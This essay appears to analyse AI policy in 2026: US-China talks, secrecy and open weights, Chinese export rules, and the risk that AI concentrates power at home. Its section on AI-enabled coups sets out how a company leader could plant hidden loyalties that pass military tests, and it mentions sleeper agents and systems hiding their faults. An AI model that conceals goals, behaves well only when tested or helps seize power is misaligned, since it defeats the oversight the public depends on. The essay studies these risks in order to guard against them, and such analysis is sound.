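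In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose to build on that fear. They expect that a state that sought AI dominance would provoke its rivals into sabotage, first through covert attacks on its training runs and eventually perhaps through strikes on its data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If each side knows the other can wreck its project, neither has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence.

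Nuclear deterrence relies on events that are hard to mistake, such as a missile launch. A decisive advance in AI might be better methods running in an ordinary-looking data centre, so a rival could miss it or attack over a false alarm. Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with the highest security levels. An isolated, heavily guarded research site keeps out thieves, but it also keeps out the spies who would reassure Beijing and the saboteurs whose threat is supposed to restrain Washington. The better the United States protects its projects from covert interference, the more this kind of deterrence depends on China threatening to attack the building or its power supply openly, which is more dangerous.

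### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials that month and kept chip controls out of the proposal. Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit, both sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly the same except that the Americans write "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI".

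Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which are serious enough to pass on. He suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government appears to have published results from the round due in November.

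On 19 November, three days after Washington announced its rule on rented chips, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed never to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Xi publicly called for AI to remain under human control, but neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

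These understandings could make an accident less likely to turn into a war. They do not limit how fast either country builds stronger models, so they don't yet make it safer for the United States to use up its lead. Trump's position is unclear. At the Shenzhen summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he said both leaders wanted regulations.

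Anthropic thinks a longer lead would give democracies more leverage in safety talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Both views imply that Beijing would bargain more seriously if it were further behind. But a government that had fallen far behind might refuse an agreement that froze its disadvantage, and the leading country would have less reason to offer it anything.

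The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify an agreement. Large clusters of chips are the easiest to verify, because they occupy buildings and draw a lot of power. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell what the chips were computing without learning the methods that each side wants to hide.

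## Deciding what to keep secret, and from whom

Many of the people best placed to find a model's faults work outside the company that built it. Secrecy meant to stop foreign spies may also prevent these people from examining the company's work.

### Five things a company can hide

| What is secret | Who does not know | What secrecy protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Foreign states, competitors, scientists and the public (Congress has little use for the file) | The lead, and safeguards that a thief could remove | Scientists cannot study the model from the inside, and customers depend on its owner |
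| Research methods | Foreign states and competitors, and therefore most scientists | Months of research | Slower research, and fewer people who might spot a mistake |
| What the newest models can do | Everyone outside the company, often including Congress | Surprise, and the knowledge of which model is worth stealing | Hospitals, banks and lawmakers prepare for last year's models |
| Evidence about safety | Scientists, Congress and the public | Ways around the safeguards, and the company's reputation | Errors that outsiders would have caught |
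| Decisions about use | Foreign states, Congress and the public | Military and intelligence plans | Nobody outside can object, which is also a danger to democratic control |

Arguments for tighter security are mostly about protecting model weights and methods. But the same guards and confidentiality agreements can also keep a failed safety test secret. A company could instead secure its weights and publish its safety test results.

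Information can be shared with some people and kept from others. A senator can read a report in a closed room without Beijing seeing it, and a scientist can query a model over a monitored connection without getting a copy of its weights. Some secrets also last longer than others. Once a company releases a model, users soon find out roughly what it can do, so secrecy about capabilities works mainly for models it hasn't released.

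Secrecy about safety evidence is the hardest to defend. A company has good reason to withhold a working method for bypassing its safeguards, at least until it has fixed the flaw, but much less reason to hide that the flaw existed.

### What secrecy did for the atomic bomb

In early 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, began asking colleagues to keep quiet about uranium research. Weeks earlier, German chemists had reported evidence that uranium atoms could split. If each split released neutrons that split more atoms, a bomb might be possible, and Szilard feared that Germany would build one first. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest holding back results on these neutrons. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway, in March and April. Two days after the second paper, two Hamburg scientists wrote to the German military about nuclear explosives.

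Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the atomic nucleus, also resisted Szilard's campaign. Situational Awareness quotes the physicist Edward Teller's recollection that Bohr insisted that "secrecy must never be introduced into physics" and that attempts to produce nuclear energy would never succeed. Bohr doubted they would succeed because he had worked out that a rare form of uranium did most of the splitting, and he thought separating enough of it would take an enormous industrial effort. Separating it did require such an effort, which the United States then made.

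Szilard had more success with graphite. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many, and in 1940 Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University found that very pure graphite would work. Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption in graphite in 1941, probably because of impurities. The German project relied on scarce heavy water from Norway instead.

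Aschenbrenner writes that secrecy came "just in time". The graphite story supports this less firmly than it first appears. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and army officials seem to have decided that purer graphite would cost too much. In 1942 Germany also chose not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale. Nobody can know whether Fermi's paper would have changed those decisions.

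Secrecy worked much less well against the Soviet Union. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov warned Stalin that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission, a sign that the work had become secret. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who both worked at Los Alamos, later passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought Soviet scientists could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spying. By that estimate, spying sped up the bomb by two or three years at most, and many historians say one or two. A shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet project regardless of what its spies learned.

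Congress knew far less about the Manhattan Project than Stalin did. The project cost about $2 billion, and officials hid the money in the military budget. In 1944 they briefed seven leaders of the House and Senate, and a few members of the House visited the Oak Ridge plant in 1945. Harry Truman, who led a Senate investigation into war spending, dropped his questions about the project when the secretary of war asked him to. He received his first full briefing 13 days after he became president.

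### Where the comparison with AI fails

The comparison with the atomic bomb works best for materials. A shortage of uranium limited the Soviet Union much as a shortage of chips limits China. In both cases, a thief could steal the design but would still need the uranium or the chips.

Nuclear secrecy is a poor guide to how long AI methods need protection. Nuclear secrets had no natural end date, and a bomb design from 1945 still worked in 1949. But if AI methods improve threefold a year, a developer using four-year-old methods needs 81 times as much compute (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) as one using the latest methods to get the same result. Most AI methods therefore need protection for months or a few years, and a company could publish them after that without reducing the US lead much.

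Unlike the bomb project, AI companies also have to sell products. They must show customers what those products can do, and rivals learn from every release what is possible, as they did about reasoning models from OpenAI's o1. The United States also lacks the near-monopoly on knowledge it had in 1945, because DeepSeek and other Chinese developers make discoveries of their own.

### What American law allows

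Officials normally keep information secret by classifying it, so that only people with a clearance may see it. A 2009 executive order lets them classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. They therefore cannot classify a training method that OpenAI's staff invent with OpenAI's money, unless the work is done under a government contract.

Congress went further for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some weapons information is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment anyone thinks of it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the rule covers even a student who works out a design alone. In 1979 the government invoked it to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from interviews and public sources. A judge issued a preliminary injunction.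 Others then published similar information, and the case ended without a definitive ruling, according to *Born secret* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

Zhang and Henderson think a company whose model explained how to build a nuclear bomb would probably break this law. If the model is closed, only the forbidden answers might count as secret, because the company can filter them. The file of an open-weight model might itself be secret from the moment of training if anyone could extract the design from it. This reading is plausible, but it relies heavily on one unfinished case.

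The rule is also limited to nuclear information. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but only with authority from Congress. A law granting that authority would face a First Amendment obstacle, since American courts rarely let the government forbid publication in advance.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventions in every field. When someone applies for a patent, defence agencies can ask the patent office to order secrecy for up to a year, and they can renew the order. Thousands of these orders are in force. But the system depends on inventors filing for patents, and an AI company that treats its best methods as trade secrets has no reason to file.

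The government has also set limits on itself. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, studied whether open research was helping the Soviet Union. It found that universities accounted for very little of the technology that the Soviets obtained. The panel recommended restricting university research only if a technology met all four of these conditions:

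1. It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon becomes a working application.
2. It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

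If the panel's test is applied to China instead of the Soviet Union, many frontier AI methods would meet the first condition and arguably the next two. A method that Chinese researchers have already found would fail the fourth. So the test would protect a few recent inventions and leave most of the field open, which seems about right for companies as well as universities.

President Reagan's directive NSDD-189 of 1985 turned the principle into policy. It says that fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use classification where national security requires control. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as distinct from proprietary research. It therefore protects openness much better at a university's AI laboratory than at OpenAI or Anthropic, which have largely stopped publishing by choice.

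No public record shows the government using the born-secret rule or the Invention Secrecy Act against a frontier model, although the public seldom hears about individual patent secrecy orders. But on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who live in the United States or work for Anthropic. Officials worried about a way around the safeguards against hacking. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

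Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It complained that the directive did not specify the security concern, and asked for a transparent process set by statute, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. Two weeks later the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reports. The department then lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them, according to DW. The department showed that it could take a product off the market within hours. But the order was a crude way to keep secrets from foreigners, because it also cut off every American customer.

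### The case for open weights

Some companies want fewer secrets and argue that openness is itself a way to lead. More than 200 companies and organisations signed the letter that Jensen Huang published in July, which dealt mainly with open weights. The copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that startups and universities can build on open-weight models without paying frontier prices, and that customers can keep their data on their own machines. It also argues that open weights help security, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and many outside researchers will find flaws that a single company misses.

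The signatories admit that nobody can recall a model after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg report that, according to CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. OpenAI and Google signed the letter, yet both keep their own best models closed. (Anthropic did not sign.) The letter is a good argument against banning open weights, but it gives little reason to release the weights of the strongest model.

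A release threatens the American lead only if it gives China something new. An American company that publishes a model no better than Kimi K3 gives Chinese developers little, and may win back some users from them. But the models have to be compared on each dangerous skill separately. Kimi K3 did far worse at exploiting Chrome than its general scores would suggest, so an American model with the same general scores could still give attackers a much better hacking tool.

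The US government has not settled its position on open models. It excluded them from its voluntary reviews of new models, set up in August, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But on the day officials presented the plan to companies, they said they were considering whether to include open models, Mitchell reports in *SCOOP* (2026). Reviews of American open models would do nothing about Chinese ones. An industry adviser told Axios that the scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

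### China's draft export limits

China's government has also begun to doubt whether it should give models away. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 14 outright bans and 26 restrictions. The bans would cover the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work.

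For other large models, exporters would need a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the controls would cover weights, source code, architecture and training techniques if a model passes any one of three tests:

| Test | Chinese models that passed it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ calculations in training | None, since the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
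| At least 2 trillion weights | Four, including Kimi K3 |
| A place in the world's top ten for performance, usage, safety or another measure | Unclear, because rankings disagree |

The second test matters most for now, because Chinese developers are short of chips and build models that have many weights but use only a fraction of them at a time. A company could avoid meeting this test by making its model slightly smaller. The third test could cover almost any successful model, depending on whose ranking officials use. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports another condition, that developers trained the model on "important data", which Chinese regulators define very broadly.

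The draft would not end open releases. It exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish quickly. It also promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft distinguishes handing over a model from letting foreigners use it as a service. A company could therefore keep the weights in China and sell access abroad, much as American companies do.

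Companies have had to register such exports since the day of the announcement. The public consultation closed on 15 November, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*, and the rules were still a draft two days later. Developers had already started to adjust. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking capabilities. It is hard to tell how much of this the draft caused, since Alibaba had withheld the weights of some strong models before.

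If more Chinese companies stopped releasing their model weights, American developers would face less competition from free models abroad, and hackers would have fewer strong models to run on their own machines. But American researchers could no longer examine the weights of the newest Chinese models, and Chinese companies would have more reason to keep strong models for internal use. Estimates of the American lead would then become less reliable.

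### Kokotajlo's case against training in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo starts from the danger that an AI system poses to its owner. In April 2025, in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he considered what would happen if a company hid its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as the best people at every mental task. His argument runs as follows:

1. The company will want to hide AGI for months while it uses the system to build better ones, because it fears competitors, a public backlash and being shut down.
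2. Only a few dozen people will then be checking whether the system is safe, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials will decide which warnings to take seriously.
3. Each outside expert is a possible leak, so that group will consult very few.
4. Some faulty systems will try to stop people from noticing the fault. Once a system is more capable than its makers and has wide access to their computers, a single fault of this kind could be catastrophic.
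5. A small, hurried group is likely to miss one.

He compares this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, then calculated that it would not. AI developers have no comparable laws for calculating how a trained model will behave, so they depend much more on testing and other people's criticism.

Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race worse. He now believes that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that Chinese intelligence will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. He wants the weights kept from terrorists, but he also wants companies to publish their best internal scores once their models pass a set level, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to internal models. Companies would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why they believe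 they are not endangering the public, which their own staff could criticise openly. He thinks these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into solving the safety problem, though he says he is not confident in the details.

Events in the summer of 2026 give some support for disclosing failures. Another company's public failure, the attack on Hugging Face, led Anthropic to discover Claude's break-ins. The same information would have done little to help a Chinese developer catch up.

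Kokotajlo's claim about rivals is weaker. China has not been racing as hard as it can, since Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying chips that Washington had approved. News that an American company had automated AI research might persuade Beijing to buy every chip it could, or to pool the ones it has. His claim about espionage is also a guess. China would learn little from published test scores if it already has spies inside the companies, but without spies it could use the scores to judge when a theft would be most worthwhile.

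Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had addressed the same question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He treated openness about code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices. He judged openness about safety techniques and goals to be plausibly good in both the short and the long run. Openness about code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could make the race closer as advanced AI arrived, until no developer could take time for precautions without falling behind. Bostrom's analysis therefore supports Kokotajlo on safety cases but gives a reason to doubt him on internal test scores.

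A rival could also exploit access for 10,000 researchers to distill the model. Suppose that 1% of them secretly work for the rival and that each researcher may send 100 questions a day. The rival would collect 300,000 answers a month, twice the total that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Lambert thought DeepSeek's total too small to matter, and the rival would need more than three and a half years to match MiniMax's 13 million. A cap on questions would therefore prevent most of the damage. Protecting the model's reasoning is harder, because safety researchers want to read it and it is also the best material to copy. A company could show full reasoning only to a few hundred people working on the company's machines.

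### Who should see the test results

American policy is currently almost the reverse of what Kokotajlo proposed. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told the NSA and other agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The head of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Companies may then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order rules out turning this examination into a compulsory licence.

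The threshold is classified, and officials decide which developers and researchers to share it with. The rest of the scheme is unclassified, but the White House has not published it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, as of September nobody was required to publish the results of a review or say which companies had taken part.

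Some of this secrecy is sensible. If the NSA published its test problems, developers could train on them, and the scores would no longer be a reliable measure of what models can do. Detailed results could show attackers which models to misuse and how. But these reasons don't justify keeping the threshold secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that export rules have for decades published their limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping the government's assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI by naming the hacking skills that trigger a review.

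The government will also need to guard the results it collects. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many companies' models could become a target. Reviewers can reduce that risk by testing models on the companies' machines and keeping no copies of the weights or records of the training methods.

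The public could then see a model's scores on dangerous skills and a readable safety case when the model goes on sale. Bostrom's worry about the race justifies some delay in publishing an internal model's scores, but not withholding them from Congress. The congressional intelligence committees read classified reports every week, so they could receive the full results, including the failures, as soon as the government's own reviewers do.

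## The objection that security does not settle who controls the government

Reports to the congressional intelligence committees are useful only while Congress can still act on them. Even if no spy copies the weights, the chip controls hold, and the United States stays a year ahead of China, data centre security does not determine who in the United States gives the models their orders.

### The argument

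1. Security decides which states can use the most capable models.
2. It does not decide who commands those models inside the state that keeps them.
3. Secrecy and central control reduce the number of people who know what the models can do and who have a say in using them.
4. People who command far more capable AI than anyone else would need less help from the soldiers, officials and employees who can now refuse them.
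5. A policy can therefore succeed against China and still give unchecked power to a president, a few officials or a company's leaders.

The argument does not depend on who holds office, and it applies to the Chinese government as well as the US government. The first two premises show only that security is not enough, which few people would deny. The more serious claim, that guarding the lead can make things worse at home, also requires the third and fourth premises.

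The third premise is true of some security measures and false of others. A physical limit on how fast data can leave a building hides nothing from Congress, but strict compartmentalization of information, or a single national project that few people may discuss, would hide a lot.

A simple calculation shows why the fourth premise matters. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of n people, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that everyone obeys is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% for five people, 12% for 20 and about 0.5% for 50. Under these assumptions, a plotter who replaced 45 of the 50 people with obedient machines would raise the chance of full obedience from about 0.5% to 59%. The 10% is invented, and refusals are not independent in practice because people watch what their colleagues do before they decide, but needing so few people would still make the plotter's task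 much easier.

Copies of one model will mostly respond to the same order in the same way, so a million copies do not provide a million separate chances of refusal. This could also work in the public's favour, because if the model reliably refused illegal orders, every copy would refuse them. Much therefore depends on who trains the model and who checks the training.

### Why a company might tell the president

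In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a small group working in secret would miss faults in its AI. He also argues that the project's leaders would have reason to tell the White House about it, even if they cared only about themselves. If they hid the project from the president, an employee might expose them and the president might shut it down. If they went to him first and asked for help in keeping a dangerous technology from China, he would probably see an employee who exposed the project as a traitor.

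The White House could then help the company prevent leaks or discredit people who leaked. Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could stop the project without the president's approval. The president could not judge the company's safety claims himself.

The group need not start with bad intentions. It might make reckless decisions in a hurry, fear being put on trial if it gave up power, and ask its AI systems how to avoid prosecution. Kokotajlo once thought the best protection was for good people to build the technology first, but he now expects that even they would be tempted.

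His account is weakest where it assumes that executives and officials will stay on the same side, because a president who understands what a company has built may prefer to take it over. One commenter on the essay is more pessimistic, arguing that power belongs to whoever decides what the system will pursue and whom it will obey. The commenter thinks that telling everyone, rather than only the president, would change little, because he could take that decision from the developers either way.

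That reply treats the government as one person. A public announcement would also reach judges, members of Congress and civil servants, whose cooperation the president would still need until AI replaced them. But the announcement would have to come early, which is a reason to worry about long periods of secrecy.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed account of the danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three mechanisms, all of which would need AI far more capable than the systems of 2025.

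The first is an AI workforce loyal to one leader, which could arise without a conspiracy. In one of their scenarios, an army buys AI-controlled robots during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and there is great pressure to deploy them quickly. The robots' developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without a clear rule for when the two conflict, and in some of those cases the robots will carry out an illegal order. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose force if machines could do the strikers' work.

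The second mechanism is a hidden loyalty, which the authors think a company's leader would be best placed to plant. It would spread in steps:

1. The chief executive replaces most of the staff with AI systems that obey him.
2. He orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him.
3. That generation designs its own successors, including military systems, with the same loyalty.
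4. The military systems behave lawfully in tests, and the army deploys them.
5. They act for him when the opportunity comes.

Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Their experiments do not show that a hidden goal would survive several generations of models and an army's own inspections, although an army that understood the technology much less well than the company would be easier to fool.

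The third mechanism is exclusive access. A few people with AI that nobody else has could use it to plan strategy, write propaganda, find gaps in the constitution, design weapons or hack the robots that the army already owns. They would not need disloyal machines in the army beforehand. They might not need most of the army either, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

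Forethought estimates that by 2030 one project might run one to ten billion copies of a human-level system, each working five times a person's hours, equivalent to five to 50 billion workers. This assumes AI needs no more computation than a human brain, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Even a far smaller workforce would outnumber the staff of any government.

This mechanism conflicts most directly with the policy of guarding the lead. While a company keeps its best model internal, it is ahead of the rest of the United States as well as China. Anthropic first used Mythos Preview about three and a half months before the release of a similar model. If automation made AI research five times as fast, the same delay would equal nearly 18 months of progress at today's pace.

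Forethought's authors therefore think the risk would be much higher with one dominant project than with several similar ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the leading companies to merge into one dominant project. Better control over AI would not remove the danger either, since a system that does exactly what its owner wants can help its owner take power.

### What "the free world" assumes

Aschenbrenner writes that the free world must win. In a June 2024 interview published as *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said Americans want to beat China because they do not want a top-down authoritarian system to win. He asked "what's the point?" if they can win only by giving the most important technology to a top-down government. He compared the plan to Britain entering the Second World War to protect Poland, only for Poland to end up under Soviet domination.

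"Free" describes how the United States is governed before one institution controls superintelligence. The argument works only if the country is still free afterwards, and the objection is that it may not be.

Presenting a technology as a matter of national survival also makes emergency powers and closed meetings easier to justify, and it can make people who ask questions look as though they are helping the enemy. The threat from China can be real and the government can still use it to escape scrutiny, as many governments have done with real threats.

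### Aschenbrenner's reliance on courts and the chain of command

Aschenbrenner's best reply starts from the power the government already has. He told Patel that the American military could kill every civilian in the country, and that private arsenals don't prevent this. His essay cites the courts and other legal restraints that do. He compared these restraints to the Landfrieden of the Holy Roman Empire, under which towns took their disputes to court instead of fighting. He thought that leaving superintelligence to private companies would undo that achievement.

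For the government project, he would also rely on Congress's control of funding and on the First Amendment. Developers would train the AI systems to follow the Constitution, much as generals are required to do.

This is a reply to the second premise. Security may not decide who commands, but the Constitution already does. The reply is correct about legal authority, and it gives the government a claim to command that no chief executive has. It is much weaker against the fourth premise, because the two centuries of success that Aschenbrenner cites come from a time when people had to carry out every order.

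Patel also disputed the record of American institutions, saying that they had nearly broken several times and that dictatorship has been the normal condition of mankind. Aschenbrenner answered that the institutions had nevertheless held. But their survival so far is weak evidence that they would hold without the usual safeguards.

Training AI to follow the Constitution is the most promising part of Aschenbrenner's reply, because it could restore the possibility of refusal in every copy. But nobody has built this safeguard yet, and he is relying on it. Presidents and courts often read the Constitution differently, so someone would have to decide whose reading the AI follows. Someone outside the president's control would also have to verify the training.

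He also wants allies to have a say, and cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed not to use nuclear weapons against others without each other's consent. The precedent is discouraging because the agreement was secret, and in 1946 Congress, unaware of it, passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain.

### Could a company overthrow the government?

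Patel suggested that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could already have his engineers find unknown flaws in Windows and break into the president's computer. Aschenbrenner replied that the government would shut Microsoft down and that the company "could not pull off a coup". Yet in Situational Awareness he says it is quite plausible that the head of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and would not need the staff's cooperation because AI would have replaced most of them.

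The two claims are consistent if superintelligence would give a company power that today's companies lack. Today's companies depend on electricity, chips, employees and police protection. A reader's comment on *On Dwarksh’s Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about Los Alamos. The laboratory built the atomic bomb, but it did not control the supply of enriched uranium and the army guarded its gates, so its scientists could hardly have dictated terms to President Truman. An AI company would need to overcome this kind of dependence, perhaps by hacking or controlling robots.

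Company leaders can also gain power without a coup. Stanger (2026) argues in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that a few private firms are already writing the rules of a system through which citizens read, deliberate and decide, and that citizens have no part in writing them.

Aschenbrenner is therefore right that private ownership does not answer the objection. But Patel saw that the same reasoning applies to a government project. If superintelligence would let a chief executive overthrow the state, it would also let a president do so, and the president already commands the army. Aschenbrenner's reply defeats the claim that companies are safer, but it also strengthens the case against an unchecked president.

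Patel thought nationalisation could not be reversed, so he preferred several competing companies with widely available AI, at least until there was clearer evidence of how fast the technology would advance. Aschenbrenner replied that two or three companies would race one another and fail to keep out spies. He admitted to "very mixed feelings" about a government project and said he was mainly predicting that the state would get involved. If he is right, working out how to control the government becomes more urgent.

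### Would Chinese control be worse?

In another chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner cites the Chinese Communist Party's detention of about a million Uyghurs, its suppression of Hong Kong and its mass surveillance. He thinks superintelligence could make this kind of rule permanent. The United States at least starts with elections, independent courts and a free press.

This reply accepts the whole argument and says that the danger at home is worth the price. Whether it is depends on how much a measure changes each risk. Let k be how many times worse Chinese domination would be than an American seizure of power. A measure is worth taking, on these two risks alone, if:

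k × fall in the chance of Chinese domination > rise in the chance of a seizure at home

Suppose that a single national project cut the chance of Chinese domination from 10% to 6%. If it raised the chance of a seizure of power at home from 1% to 4%, the project would be worthwhile even if the two outcomes were equally bad. If it raised that chance to 13%, the project would be worthwhile only if Chinese domination were more than three times as bad as a seizure at home. These numbers are made up, and nobody has reliable ones, but the example shows that "China would be worse" cannot by itself justify a national project. That argument does justify measures that make theft harder with almost no effect on who holds power at home.

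Aschenbrenner's own reason for preferring democracy also limits his reply. He says he does not know which values are right, so he trusts competition, experiment and the correction of errors. An American ruler whom nobody could remove would also end all three.

### What a thief escapes

Supporters of security have a third reply, that theft removes every check on a model at once. A developer can monitor a model's users, bind them by contract and train the model to refuse illegal orders. A thief escapes the monitoring and the contract, and can retrain the model to stop refusing. A foreign intelligence service also does not obey American courts.

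On this view, security and control are not separate questions, and that is partly right. No rule built into a model is safe if someone can secretly copy or alter the weights. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar agree, and want security strong enough to stop even a company's senior executives from doing so. But this is a reason to guard the weights, not to hide what a model can do or who has been using it. "Every check" is also too strong, since the thief would still need chips and face other armed states.

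### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best recent test of these replies began with a contract between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those terms and could not directly see how the department used the model.

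In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If Anthropic is right about surveillance, a promise to obey the law protects Americans less than it seems to.

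On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. He gave them three days to accept. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The Act is a law for directing industry in the national interest.

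Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF and the tremendous leaders I appoint". Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within days of the dispute becoming public, according to the newsletter Control Plane's *AI Is Already a National Security Concern* (2026).

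Trump's claim is strong when applied to weapons, since few people would want a software company to direct a war. It is weaker when applied to surveillance of the American public, because that is not a decision about how to fight.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair hearing. She wrote, "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check." The government's only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Its lawyers had by then largely dropped the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. Lin also noted that the government had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and kept negotiating with it afterwards.

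The government had already retreated on some points in court. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists Justice Department statements that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War.

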